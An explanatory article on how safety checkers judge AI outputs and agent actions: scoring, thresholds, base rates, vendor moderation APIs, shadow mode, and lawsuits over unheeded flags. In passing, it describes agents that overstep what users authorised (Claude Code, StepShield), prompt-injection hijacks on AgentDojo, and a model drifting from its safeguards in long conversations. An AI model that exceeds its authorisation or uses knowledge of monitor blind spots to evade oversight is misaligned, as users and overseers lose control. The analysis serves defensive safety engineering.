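# Safety Verdicts on AI Outputs: When to Warn, Hold or Block

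## What a safety verdict is and what can be done with it

Many AI products run a second program, called a checker, alongside the language model. The checker reads what the model has written or is about to do and assesses whether it is harmful or wrong. Its assessment of one output or action is a safety verdict. In some products, the verdict determines whether the output reaches anyone. In others, the verdict goes into a log or to a developer, and the output is released regardless.

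*New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a developer's request to OpenAI's API (the interface through which outside programs call its models) for both a chatbot answer and moderation scores. The scores marked the user's message as harmful, and also the model's answer, because the model had not refused. The API still returned the answer. The developer objected that the feature doesn't stop anything. A reply explained that the scores give developers visibility, and that their own programs have to act on them before showing anything to a user. If a developer turns on the scores but writes no code to act on them, users will still see answers that the scores have correctly marked as harmful.

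This arrangement is detection-only, meaning that somebody receives the verdict but the verdict does not itself change what the user gets. In an enforced gate, a flagged output cannot go ahead unless a person or another check overturns the verdict. The same checker can be used either way. agentgateway's *OpenAI moderation*, the manual page of a program that sits between applications and AI models, describes two ways to connect OpenAI's moderation model. One returns an error message instead of an answer when the user's message is flagged, and the other returns the answer with the flags attached.

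### From text to score to verdict

Many checkers are language models. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one trained at Meta. Its input has four parts: a list of harm categories with guidelines, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's answer, the conversation, and a format for the reply. The reply starts with "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, then lists the categories violated. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" can serve as a score between 0 and 1.

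The instruction about whose words to judge matters because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo. The answer falls under criminal planning even though the question is safe.

*Granite Guardian* (2024) calculates the score slightly differently. Its checker answers "Yes" or "No", but some of the probability may fall on variants such as lower-case "yes". The method therefore adds up the probabilities of all the yes-variants among the most likely tokens, then does the same for the no-variants. If the sums are 0.70 for yes and 0.25 for no, the score is yes's share of the total, 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74.

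A score becomes a verdict once somebody picks a threshold. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guardrail for chatbots in Bangla, refuses any prompt with an unsafe score of at least 0.43. Below that, it sends the prompt to review if the classifier's uncertainty is too high and otherwise lets it through. Its developers chose the cut-offs to balance catching unsafe prompts against flagging safe ones, and they keep a lower refusal threshold of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts. A prompt that scores 0.40 is refused only under the lower threshold.

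Thresholds can also become outdated. OpenAI tells developers that it keeps upgrading the model behind its moderation scores, so rules based on particular scores may need recalibrating. It also says that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing it is refusing.

With an AI agent, a model that runs commands and operates other software, the checker can judge a proposed action before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive rationalisation could lead it to approve something dangerous. A fast first pass gives a one-token yes or no and leans towards blocking. Whatever it flags goes to a slower pass, which reasons before deciding. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions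 on several paid plans since August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

### Who receives the verdict, and what can follow

A verdict can go to the developer's program, as in the forum case, or to the provider's staff. OpenAI says in *Transparency and content moderation* that its team may review flagged content and that the company may restrict accounts. If a reviewer opens the flag after the user has read the answer, the provider can still restrict the account but can no longer withhold the answer.

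End users sometimes get the result directly. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts in a conversation and, if it finds them, shows a banner pointing to human support. The AI agent can also get the result. When Claude Code's checker refuses a command, the agent receives the refusal, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer path.

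What happens to the output is a matter for the delivery policy, the rule that maps verdicts to consequences. Apart from simply delivering the output, the options are these:

- Log: the system records the verdict and delivers the output unchanged. (Doing this on live traffic to measure a checker's errors before relying on it is called shadow mode.)
- Warn: the output goes out, and the recipient gets a notice that it may be harmful or wrong.
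- Hold: the system keeps the output or action back until a person or a second check has decided on it.
- Replace: the recipient gets something else, such as a refusal or a safer answer.
- Block: the output never arrives, or the action never runs.

ChatGPT uses several of these. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that when the company detects problematic content, it typically warns the user or blocks the model from responding. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* also describes a hold for some requests in those two fields, in which the response waits for an extra automated check and then may continue or not appear at all. An unverified output, one for which the checker returns no usable verdict, needs its own rule.

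Products with several checkers also need a rule for when the checkers disagree. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail for systems of cooperating agents, can allow an event, send feedback to the agent, pause for the user's confirmation, or block. If its checkers disagree, it applies the most restrictive decision. This rule is simple and predictable, but the false alarms add up. If ten independent checkers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless outputs, together they will flag almost 10%.

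### Why most flags can be wrong

Three easily confused rates describe a checker's errors. The detection rate is the share of harmful outputs that the checker flags; the rest are misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful.

Anthropic measured the first two for Claude Code. The full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user authorised. That 17% is only about nine cases, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The fast first pass alone missed only 6.6% but wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls, so adding the second pass lowers detection somewhat but greatly reduces false alarms.

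A recipient can't judge how far to trust a flag from the checker's detection and false-positive rates alone, because precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on how common harm is. For example, a hypothetical product has 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its checker flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the harmless ones, producing 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. About 8% of the 10,890 flags are correct.

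The general formula, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives it, with the harmful share of all outputs as the base rate, is:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about tools that predict violent reoffending, turns this into a minimum for the checker's detection rate divided by its false positive rate. If 1% of cases are positive, that ratio must be at least 99 for half the flags to be right. At the invented product's base rate of 0.1%, it must be at least 999, but the checker's ratio is 90. With detection still at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half the flags to be right.

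The invented base rate is probably not too pessimistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. These rough estimates count messages that show distress, not harmful answers. But at a base rate of 0.01%, fewer than one in a hundred of the same checker's flags would be correct.

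Some real checkers have false positive rates well above 1%. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a later version of Meta's checker, and found that it flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a test in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent, the checker caught only 54% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. A single checker's accuracy also varies by type of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports scores of 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, out of a maximum of 1, on a measure that combines precision and detection across all thresholds.

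A checker's published precision, the share of its alerts that are right, depends on the base rate in the test set. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go beyond their instructions, reports that about 60% of one checker's alerts were right. Rogue cases made up 8.1% of the test set, a base rate the paper describes as realistic. The checker detected 95.4% of the rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. If one case in 1,000 were rogue and those two rates stayed the same, its precision would be below 2%.

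### How much harm a verdict prevents

A correct flag prevents nothing until somebody, or some piece of software, acts on it. The heeding rate is the share of correctly flagged outputs that the recipient actually stops or disregards. Then:

share of harm prevented = detection rate × heeding rate

The heeding rate is the share of correct flags that people heed. It is 1 for a gate that nobody can bypass, but with detection only, it depends on the recipients. Suppose recipients in the hypothetical product heed 20% of correct flags.

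| | Detection-only, 20% heeded | Enforced gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harms prevented, of 1,000 | 180 | 900 |
| Harms that get through | 820 | 100 |
| Harmless outputs withheld | up to the recipients | 9,990 |

The harms prevented and the harmless outputs withheld both matter. The gate prevents five times as much harm as detection-only, but it withholds eleven harmless outputs for every harmful one it stops. Under detection-only, recipients who cannot tell correct flags from false ones, and so act on 20% of each, will also discard harmless outputs, though fewer (1,998).

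The harm from wrongly withholding an output depends on the product. Anthropic says a false positive in Claude Code leads to a single retry, and the agent usually finds another approach. But a person whose medical question goes unanswered may have no other way to get the information.

The identity is also useful for deciding what to improve. If recipients heed 20% of flags, replacing the 90% checker with a perfect one would prevent 20 more harms, while getting recipients to heed 40% of the existing checker's flags would prevent 180 more.

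It simplifies by counting all harms as equal and assuming that a harm, once stopped, stays stopped. Experiments on AI agents test the second assumption, since an agent can respond to a flag by trying something else. In *EviACT* (2026), a coding agent worked on 300 software bugs with the same automatic checks in two arrangements. It resolved 72.7% when the checks only gave it feedback and 81.0% when a failed check blocked the next step. Enforcement clearly helped there, though the checks were designed to detect bad repairs rather than harm.

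The results on safety are more mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents that were given predictions of what their next action would lead to. The predictions came either as advice or through a gate that sent risky actions back for revision. On digital office-style tasks, the gate raised all four agents' scores for keeping to safety rules by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, but task completion fell for three of them. Advice raised the safety score for two agents and lowered it for the other two. In simulated household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks that one agent completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33%, but the other three did slightly or clearly worse than with no predictions.

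The advice figures also show that agents can change their plans in response to advice without making them safer, so a change of plan alone should not count as heeding the advice. On the digital tasks, agents that consulted a prediction changed their planned action about nine times in ten, but by the paper's separate count of safety improvements, the best agent improved in 20% of cases and the worst in none.

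## Verdicts returned to developers

When a verdict goes to a developer, the heeding rate (the share of correct flags that are acted on) depends on code the developer wrote before the verdict arrived. The rate is 100% if the program withholds every flagged answer and zero if it never reads the flag.

### What OpenAI's API sends back

OpenAI added moderation scores to its ordinary generation requests on June 4, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The developer adds one setting to the request to name the moderation model. The response then contains the generated answer and two moderation results, one for the input and one for the output.

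Each result has an overall flag, true or false, then thirteen harm categories, each with its own flag and a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, uses a frame from a war film as an example. The moderation model scores the frame 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and flags the first but not the second.

"The model still generates normally," OpenAI tells developers in the guide, and they should review the results before showing the answer to anyone. It describes the scores as signals for the application's own policy and not as an automatic blocking decision. That leaves the developer's program with four jobs. It has to check that both results contain scores and not an error message, read the flags, decide what to do, and keep the answer back until it has decided. (If the answer streams to the user word by word, the scores arrive only after the last word.)

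OpenAI's sample code does the first two jobs. The Python and JavaScript versions stop if either check returns an error, and otherwise print the two flags and end. The code is only a demonstration, so it can't fairly be expected to include a complete policy. But if a developer pastes it into a product and adds a line to display the answer, the program will stop when a check returns an error but still display the answer when a check finds harm.

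The result for the input also arrives after the model has answered, too late to keep a harmful prompt from reaching it. Screening prompts first requires a separate call to OpenAI's standalone moderation service, which a reply in *New feature* recommended. Another developer in the thread still liked the combined version. In a chain of model calls, each output becomes the next input, so the score returned with the first answer saves a separate check before the second call.

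### A "block" setting that didn't block

The program agentgateway can add the moderation setting to every request it forwards to OpenAI. Its configuration file has one mode for the input and another for the output, and each can be "block" or "score". The gateway passes these values on, and OpenAI decides what to do with them.

agentgateway reports a test of this on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. When the input was flagged, OpenAI returned the completed answer with the moderation results attached, whichever mode the file specified. The manual now warns readers to treat inline moderation as a source of signals and to use the gateway's own guard if they need to stop a request.

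This probably still holds, though the evidence is indirect. OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-5, and no retest on them has turned up. Its current guide, with samples written for GPT-6.2 Astra, describes no blocking mode and keeps the sentence about generating normally. The changelog lists no blocking option for inline moderation up to November 24, 2026. (OpenAI does block some API requests by other means, and since June 2026 it has given developers a dashboard that shows them.)

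A "block" setting that doesn't block is arguably worse than no setting, because a colleague who audits the configuration file will read it and conclude that the application stops flagged prompts.

### How Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle divide the work

Developers using Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, can set up a group of checks called a guardrail and choose whether it acts on harmful prompts and responses or only reports them. Amazon's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions: blocking the content, masking personal details with tags such as {NAME}, or detecting the content, which records the finding in a trace and changes nothing.

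In the example for detect mode, a violence filter set to high strength detects violence with low confidence, and the trace records the detection and the action "NONE". In block mode, the filter would have blocked the text despite the low confidence because its strength was set to high. The developer can see this in the trace and lower the strength before switching to block mode.

To use InvokeGuardrailChecks, which AWS launched on June 16, 2026, the developer's program sends it text and names the checks to run. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes it as detect-only, meaning it returns scores between 0 and 1 and never blocks, passes or redacts anything. The response format in AWS's technical reference, *InvokeGuardrailChecks*, has no "flagged" field. OpenAI returns a verdict with its scores, but with InvokeGuardrailChecks the developer's own code has to produce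 the verdict by comparing a score with a threshold. Scores for harmful content and prompt attacks express severity, while those for personal data express confidence, so using one cut-off of 0.5 for everything would make little sense.

By contrast, Microsoft's Azure content filters block by default any prompt or answer that they rate medium or high in severity for violence, hate, sexual content or self-harm, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Every customer can change the severity threshold, but for those four categories they need Microsoft's approval to use "annotate only", which returns the ratings without blocking. Only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and Microsoft says that no one can currently become one. These rules apply to the older, "classic" version of its portal. Microsoft is less restrictive about some other checks, and lets developers choose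 annotation without blocking for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its restrictions) and copyrighted material.

For agents built in its Foundry service, Microsoft offers only one action, "annotate and block", so developers can't choose to annotate without blocking. With ordinary models, though, developers get some verdicts to handle even when blocking is on. Under the default setting, a low-severity answer goes through with its rating attached, and the developer's program can act on the rating or ignore it.

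Oracle lets customers who run models on dedicated hardware choose between two modes for each check, which it announced in *Add AI Guardrails to OCI Generative AI Dedicated AI Cluster Endpoints* (2026). "Inform" runs the model and returns the findings with the response. "Block" aims to reject the request with an error such as "Inappropriate content detected!" According to Oracle's *Creating an Endpoint*, inform mode will "aim to inform the user", but the findings go to whatever called the endpoint, usually a program. A person typing into a chatbot sees them only if the program displays them.

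For models on shared hardware, Oracle's *Guradrails for OCI Generative AI* describes a separate call that returns scores without changing the model's behaviour. The content-moderation scores are either 0 or 1, so developers have no threshold to tune.

| Product | Default | What the developer gets | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI inline moderation | Off until requested | The answer, with flags and scores for both sides | Developer's program |
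| Bedrock guardrail | AWS's guide to the actions names none | Detect: a trace. Block: a replacement message | Detect: developer. Block: the guardrail |
| Bedrock InvokeGuardrailChecks | Detect-only, with no other mode | Scores only | Developer's program |
| Azure content filters | Block at medium severity and above | An error or cut-off answer if blocked, otherwise ratings | The filter; below its threshold, the developer's program |
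| Oracle, shared hardware | Only basic output filtering | Scores, if the developer makes the extra call | Developer's program |
| Oracle, dedicated hardware | Oracle's setup page names none | Inform: response and findings. Block: an error | Inform: developer's program. Block: the endpoint |

### Where the protection gets lost

The simplest failure is a program that never reads the verdict, which can happen even when the developer is careful. agentgateway delivers OpenAI's moderation results only to programs that use OpenAI's response format, so a program that uses Anthropic's format never receives them. The developer who opened *New feature* found the results in a different part of the raw response from the one given in the documentation. Code that looked in the documented place and treated a missing flag as "not flagged" would let everything through.

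Code can also read a verdict but handle it wrongly. If a developer asks OpenAI for several alternative answers at once, each has its own moderation result, and code that reads only the first leaves the others unchecked. OpenAI's moderation model checks for harassment, hate and several other categories only in text, so an image sent without text scores 0 in all of them even though the model hasn't checked the image for those categories. The response has a field showing which kinds of input each score applies to, but it only helps developers who know to read it.

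Thresholds cause trouble when developers copy them from another system, even if the setting has the same name. On Bedrock, a high filter strength blocks content even when the filter has low confidence that it is harmful. On Azure, a high threshold blocks only the most severe content. A team that moved from Bedrock to Azure and kept everything on "high" would switch from a strict setting to a lenient one without noticing. One Microsoft page describes filtering from low severity upwards as the strictest configuration, but another labels the same setting "least restrictive".

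Numerical cut-offs have the same problem. *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, the manual page of another gateway, uses cut-offs of 0.3 for violence and 0.5 for threatening harassment in its example. It also tells developers to adjust them after looking at the verdicts in their own logs, but that takes much longer than copying the two numbers. Even a tested cut-off can become outdated, since OpenAI keeps upgrading the model that produces its scores. Oracle's *Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Since May 26, 2026, developers have been able to keep their program on one version of Oracle's checks, so the checks' behaviour doesn't change.

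The blocking guard in agentgateway's example checks only requests. A developer who copies it will screen what users write but not what the model writes back, so harmful advice from the model would get through.

An agent needs checks on more than the user's messages and its final answer, because it also sends text to tools and reads what they return. On Microsoft's platform, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail scans the user's messages and the final answer for violence, but not the text that passes between the agent and its tools. Architects at Oracle A-Team warn more generally against assuming that the same guardrails automatically inspect every call to a model.

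Testing in the wrong place can hide such gaps. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, answered a customer whose custom filter worked in the "Try it out" window but not when the same model ran through an agent. Varshney said the older agent workflow probably didn't apply the filter consistently. This is a single support case, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

### The case for leaving the decision to the developer

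Although a verdict can be lost in many ways, the main argument against having providers simply block outputs is that the application has information the checker lacks. A violent film still gets the same score of 0.86 in a film archive, where it is ordinary material, as in an app for small children, where it is a problem.

agentgateway's manual has a better example, probably by accident. Its test message for both features is "I want to harm myself". The blocking guard returns an error with the text "Content blocked by moderation policy". With inline moderation, OpenAI flags the message for self-harm and still returns the model's answer, which begins by saying how sorry it is that the person feels this way. The moderation model doesn't flag that answer. A developer who has both the answer and the flag can show the first and use the second to add a crisis line. The developer of a gate could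 write a kinder error message, of course, but the person would still not get the answer.

AWS makes a related argument about agents in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). An agent may take dozens of steps to fulfil one request, and the steps carry different risks. Reading a public web page and sending an email to a customer probably shouldn't have the same threshold. When the API returns only scores, the developer can set a separate threshold for each step, and can retry the step or send it to a person instead of blocking it.

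False positives strengthen the case for returning verdicts to developers, since they can far outnumber correct flags when harm is rare. A provider that blocks for everybody has to choose one default for hospitals, novelists and schools, while a developer with one product can find out how much harm a wrongly withheld answer does there.

All of this supports giving developers the option. It is a weaker argument for making detection-only the default, because it depends on developers using what they know. If a developer does nothing, Azure blocks content of medium severity, while OpenAI's inline moderation stays off. People are also more likely to notice a wrongly blocked answer than a harmful one that got through because its flag was ignored. The block produces an error and perhaps a complaint, which give the developer a reason to adjust the filter, whereas the program handles the harmful answer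 like any other.

### Shadow mode

Even a firm believer in blocking should accept detection-only as a way to measure a checker before enforcing its verdicts. Bedrock's detect mode exists for this purpose. agentgateway has the same feature, named audit mode, and Databricks, a data and AI company, calls it a dry run. The developer looks at what the checker flags, adjusts the thresholds, and then turns on blocking.

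Shadow mode measures some errors much better than others. Suppose the developer of the invented product from the earlier calculation runs the checker in shadow mode over a million outputs and gets 10,890 flags. If reviewers read a random 500 of them, they should find about 41 correct ones, which is enough to show that most flags are false. Because nearly all outputs are harmless, dividing the number of false flags by the total number of outputs gives a good estimate of the false positive rate.

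Misses are harder to find, because the 100 harmful outputs that the checker missed are scattered among 989,110 unflagged ones. If the reviewers read 1,000 of those at random, they have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding a single miss. So the developer can learn little about the detection rate from shadow mode alone. To measure that rate, the developer needs examples already known to be harmful, and *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails* advises sending requests that the guard should deny as well as requests that it should pass.

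The trial also has drawbacks. agentgateway points out that an outside checker adds the same delay and costs the same in audit mode as when it enforces. Microsoft says its guardrails add roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check. The larger drawback is that every harmful output still goes out, even when the checker has correctly flagged it. If a team forgets to end the trial, its product remains detection-only and nobody acts on the verdicts.

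### How many developers act on the scores

We found no published measurement of how many developers act on these scores, or of how many flagged answers their programs still deliver. One developer in the forum thread *New feature* worried that the scores would give "false confidence", but a forum thread can't establish either rate. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that a person review outputs before use wherever possible, especially in high-stakes fields and for code, but gives no figure for how many developers arrange this.

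Providers can't easily find out what developers do with the scores. OpenAI can count the requests for moderation scores, but the decision to show or withhold the answer happens later, in the developer's program. An outside researcher could learn more by testing a sample of finished applications with prompts that reliably produce flagged answers and counting how many of those answers come back. That count wouldn't distinguish developers who ignore the scores from developers who never requested them, unless the developers also let the researcher see their code.

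## Flags that stay with the provider or go to a third party

In a consumer service such as ChatGPT, the provider runs both the checker and the application, so no outside developer has to write code that acts on a flag. What happens next depends on the provider's own rules and staff. Often, neither the user nor anyone else who could help or might be in danger knows about the flag.

### The path of a flag

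A classifier first scores a message, an image or a whole conversation. If the score is high enough, the conversation can go into a review queue, where a person reads it in context. The reviewer decides whether the danger is serious, specific and imminent enough to meet the threshold for action. If it is, the provider can restrict the account, show the user a crisis message, notify a parent, or tell the police.

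Crisis messages often don't go through most of this process. A banner can appear as soon as the classifier raises a flag, and the model may recommend a hotline without any flag. So a user can receive crisis messages even if nobody reads the flags on the conversation.

The heeding rate is therefore the product of the rates at each step. Suppose reviewers open half of the correct flags, decide that 40% of those meet the threshold, and notify somebody in time for 80% of the ones that do. Only 16% of correct flags then lead to help. In the four cases below, the process stopped at different steps.

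| Case | Where the flag stopped | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Raine v. OpenAI | At the classifier, according to the complaint | OpenAI denies causing the death and points to ChatGPT's referrals to help |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Inside OpenAI, before any report to the police | Whether the threshold or executives stopped it |
| Threat in Florida | It reached the police | The criminal charge was pending when reported |
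| Test of ChatGPT for Teens | Somewhere before the parent, for most test accounts | Whether the alerts were active yet |

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) contains their claims about the flags, which no court has yet tested.

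The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI could stop conversations and send messages to human reviewers, but its systems "never stopped any conversations with Adam". *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the same figures from the original complaint.

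If the figures are right, 196 of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the system's cut-off for a flag was fairly low. A low cut-off is reasonable when a flag only brings a conversation to somebody's attention, but such a flag would be a poor basis for calling the police.

The weekly count is weaker evidence than it looks. The complaint also says that Raine's use had grown to more than 300 chats a day by April. A checker that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages would produce about 21 false flags a week for anyone who sent 300 harmless messages a day. A provider that counts flags to find people at risk has to allow for how much each person writes. The 23 messages above 90% are harder to attribute to false flags, and a reviewer could have read all of them in a few minutes.

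The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's system missed a risk, scoring the last image Raine uploaded, on the day he died, at 0% for self-harm. A gate that checked each upload separately would have let that image through, however strictly OpenAI enforced it. According to the complaint, OpenAI could also have analysed whole conversations, and the pattern across months would have been obvious. That would have required a different check from the one that scored the image.

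The complaint cites OpenAI's documentation as claiming up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content. That figure deserves less weight than it may seem to, because signs of suicidal thoughts are so rare in ChatGPT messages (about 0.05%, by OpenAI's estimate) that a checker which never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

The complaint blames a deliberate policy for letting the conversations continue. It alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". The complaint contrasts this with copyright, where ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of a book. The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could have blocked answers, but weaker evidence that it should have, because a person in crisis who gets an error message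 may have nobody else to talk to. Sending the conversation to a reviewer or notifying a parent wouldn't have had that drawback.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT didn't cause it. In its filing, OpenAI said ChatGPT directed Raine to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". It also said he told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that people he had reached out to had ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing and said OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else, including Raine.

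OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, it said that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The 100 referrals and the 377 flags don't contradict each other. ChatGPT can have recommended help many times without anyone at OpenAI reading a single flag. The referrals do count against any suggestion that the product never responded to the danger at all. But they left it to a 16-year-old to act on the advice, and if he had already told ChatGPT that people ignored him, as OpenAI says, another recommendation to reach out was probably less likely to work. (How often people act on warnings in general is a matter for a later section.)

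Such referrals may also have been inconsistent. The complaint quotes a post OpenAI published on the day of the original suit, which says ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline at first but might give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages. It also cites OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o, the model Raine used. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions on single prompts and 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. So the model's advice was least dependable in long conversations, where a provider has also had the most time to collect flags.

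#### Where the case stands

In early 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raine suit (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen cases by July, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

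Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on December 1, 2026, before Judge Ethan Schulman. On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. We found no trial date and no ruling on the Raines' allegations.

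A central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law, as Focal News explains. The families argue that ChatGPT's design choices are product defects. If they succeed, a court could examine the decision to leave flags unread as part of the product's design. Otherwise, they can still argue negligence, but they would have to show that OpenAI acted unreasonably.

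### Tumbler Ridge and the threat in Florida

On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed and injured people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had previously flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", and seven suits filed in San Francisco in April accuse the company of negligence for not telling the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026).

This flag got further than the ones in the Raine complaint. According to Business Today, OpenAI's safety team knew about the conversations, but the company didn't alert the police because the conversations didn't meet its threshold for a referral. The plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson (2026), says that OpenAI has acknowledged not alerting law enforcement and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly in the week before the suits. The complaints also allege that the shooter opened a second account and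 continued the same conversations, and that OpenAI again did nothing. If that is true, it shows that a measure against one account can achieve little when the person can open another.

New lawsuits in September gave a different explanation for the silence. They allege that the safety team recommended referring the account to the authorities, and that officials responsible for public relations, including chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, overrode it (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI disputes these claims. British Columbia has also sued the company and Altman.

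The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the conversations fell below the threshold, OpenAI would have to consider lowering it, which would mean reporting more people who were never going to hurt anyone. If the safety team wanted to report the account and executives stopped it, a lower threshold would change nothing, and OpenAI would need to limit who can overrule a reviewer.

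We can't tell from the shooting alone whether the threshold was too high. This flagged user went on to kill people, but we don't know how many other users had similar conversations and harmed no one. Reporting every such user to the police would seem an easy choice if there were ten of them, but not if there were 50,000.

In a 2026 case in Florida, Anthropic's safety systems flagged something a woman had written to Claude and passed it to a human reviewer, Business Today reports. The reviewer judged it a credible threat and told law enforcement. Deputies identified the woman, went to her home and detained her without incident. She faces a charge of making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida.

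The contrast with Tumbler Ridge shows that a provider can take a flag from classifier to police, and that at least one provider's threshold is low enough for this to happen. But nobody can know what the woman would have done, so we can't conclude that Anthropic prevented an attack. We also can't compare the companies' thresholds from one case each, because the two users may have written very different things.

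The charge may also raise a legal problem, because Florida's law covers threats made in a way that lets another person view them. A defence lawyer could argue that someone typing to a chatbot doesn't expect a person to read the message, while a prosecutor could answer that the provider's policies allow for human review. The outcome could affect what police can do with future reports, though a provider may have good reason to warn police even if no crime has occurred.

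### Do the alerts reach parents?

After the Raine suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls, including notifications when a teenager may be in distress. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI announced a "trusted contact" feature that would let adult users choose someone to be notified when they may need support. Both features send a flag to someone who knows the user, instead of leaving it with OpenAI.

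On August 18, 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, which has these parental alerts and extra limits on topics such as suicide and eating disorders. The Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, an organisation that evaluates technology for families, tested the product and published the results in October. It rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for children under 18.

The researchers posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, and experts reviewed the answers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*. To test the alerts, the researchers created more than a dozen accounts for users aged 13 to 17, linked them to parent accounts, and spent up to an hour on each writing explicitly about suicidal intent, self-harm or eating disorders.

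None of these new accounts produced an alert during the sessions. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* reports that the researchers received four alerts in their broader testing, from accounts with longer conversation histories. Three were about suicide or self-harm and one was about an eating disorder.

OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how the safeguards work in practice. It told Common Sense afterwards that parents can receive notifications only once the accounts have been linked for three hours, and said that most of the testing may have happened before the controls were fully active. Common Sense replied that only some of its accounts were within the three-hour window, and stood by its findings.

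The objection matters because the estimated alert rate depends heavily on how many accounts were fully active. If 12 were and none produced an alert, the true alert rate for such conversations would probably be below about 22% (at 95% confidence). With only four active accounts, it could be as high as 53%. Even the higher rate would be poor for explicit statements of suicidal intent. The news reports don't give the number of active accounts.

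The four alerts from older accounts fit OpenAI's explanation, since those accounts had more time to become active, but the system may instead need a long history before it sends an alert. Testers could distinguish between these explanations by linking new accounts, waiting a day and then starting the same conversations. They should also keep monitoring the parent accounts after each session ends, in case an alert arrives late.

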